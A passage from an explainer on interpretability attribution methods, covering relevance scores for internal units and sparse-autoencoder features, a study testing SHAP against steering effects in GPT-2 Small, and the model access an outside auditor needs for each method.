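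Imperfect scores are good enough for this use, because people can run the classifier after each change and see whether it worked. A misleading highlight wastes some time but can't create a false discovery. But the search took a lot of human effort and covered only variations on examples people already had. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the technique would be hard to scale up.

### Scores for features inside the network

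The same formulas can score a network's internal units, with a unit's activation replacing the input feature. For the small network at (2, 1), gradient times activation gives the hidden units scores of 3, −1 and 0, the same as their LRP relevances. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 3, because the output is a linear function of the hidden units. In a deep network, more nonlinear layers usually follow a given unit, so its score can differ from the effect of setting the unit to zero.

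LRP also scores a model's internal units as it works back to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at an internal layer to score individual attention heads. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find units in the model Phi-1.5 that mattered when it completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of these units responded to text about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly activated a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the units can affect the output, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often the scores identify the right units.

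Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The documentation of LXT, the software for AttnLRP, suggests using relevance scores to help label these features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP scores for these features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features and computed SHAP scores for the classifiers. Then they steered GPT-2 itself by raising one feature at a time and measured the change in its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".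 The table shows rank correlations across 116 features.

| Score | Size of the steering effect | Direction of the steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, classifier with a hidden layer | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, classifier with a hidden layer | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP and integrated gradients had statistically significant correlations with the size of the effect in all three comparisons, but none with its direction. For the classifier with a hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

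The failure to predict direction may come more from averaging than from SHAP. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.29 and 0.30 gets a score of −0.02, even though raising it raises the classifier's output. The weights, which don't have this problem, did predict direction. SHAP scores for individual sentences also predicted it better than the averages did, but their correlation with direction was still only 0.144 for active features in the linear classifier.

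The correlations with size also need caution. Xie and Al-Moubayed gave features with larger typical activations a larger push, and such features also tend to have larger SHAP scores, which could explain part of the correlation. Because the scores explain the classifiers, a mismatch with GPT-2 could mean that a classifier used the features differently from how GPT-2 used them.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

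### What an outside auditor can run

These methods differ in how much access to the model they need:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients, AttnLRP | Weights and internal activations, for the backward pass |
| Attention weights | Internal activations |
| Scores for internal features | Internal activations, and usually the weights |
| ContextCite | The probability of a given response for an edited context |

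An auditor who can only send text to a company's model and read its replies can't run the first three methods. The company could compute the scores instead, but the auditor would have to trust that the company used the right model and settings. The auditor couldn't randomise the weights or repeat the calculation, so a misleading saliency map could go unnoticed.

ContextCite needs less access to the model, but a service that returns only text still doesn't provide enough. For a short answer such as "yes" or "no", the auditor can estimate its probability by asking many times. With 400 replies per subset, the estimate is typically off by up to 2.5 percentage points, and 32 subsets take 12,800 runs. A long response is unlikely to recur word for word, so counting replies won't work. The auditor also can't remove hidden instructions that the company adds to the context, although these may have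 caused the response.
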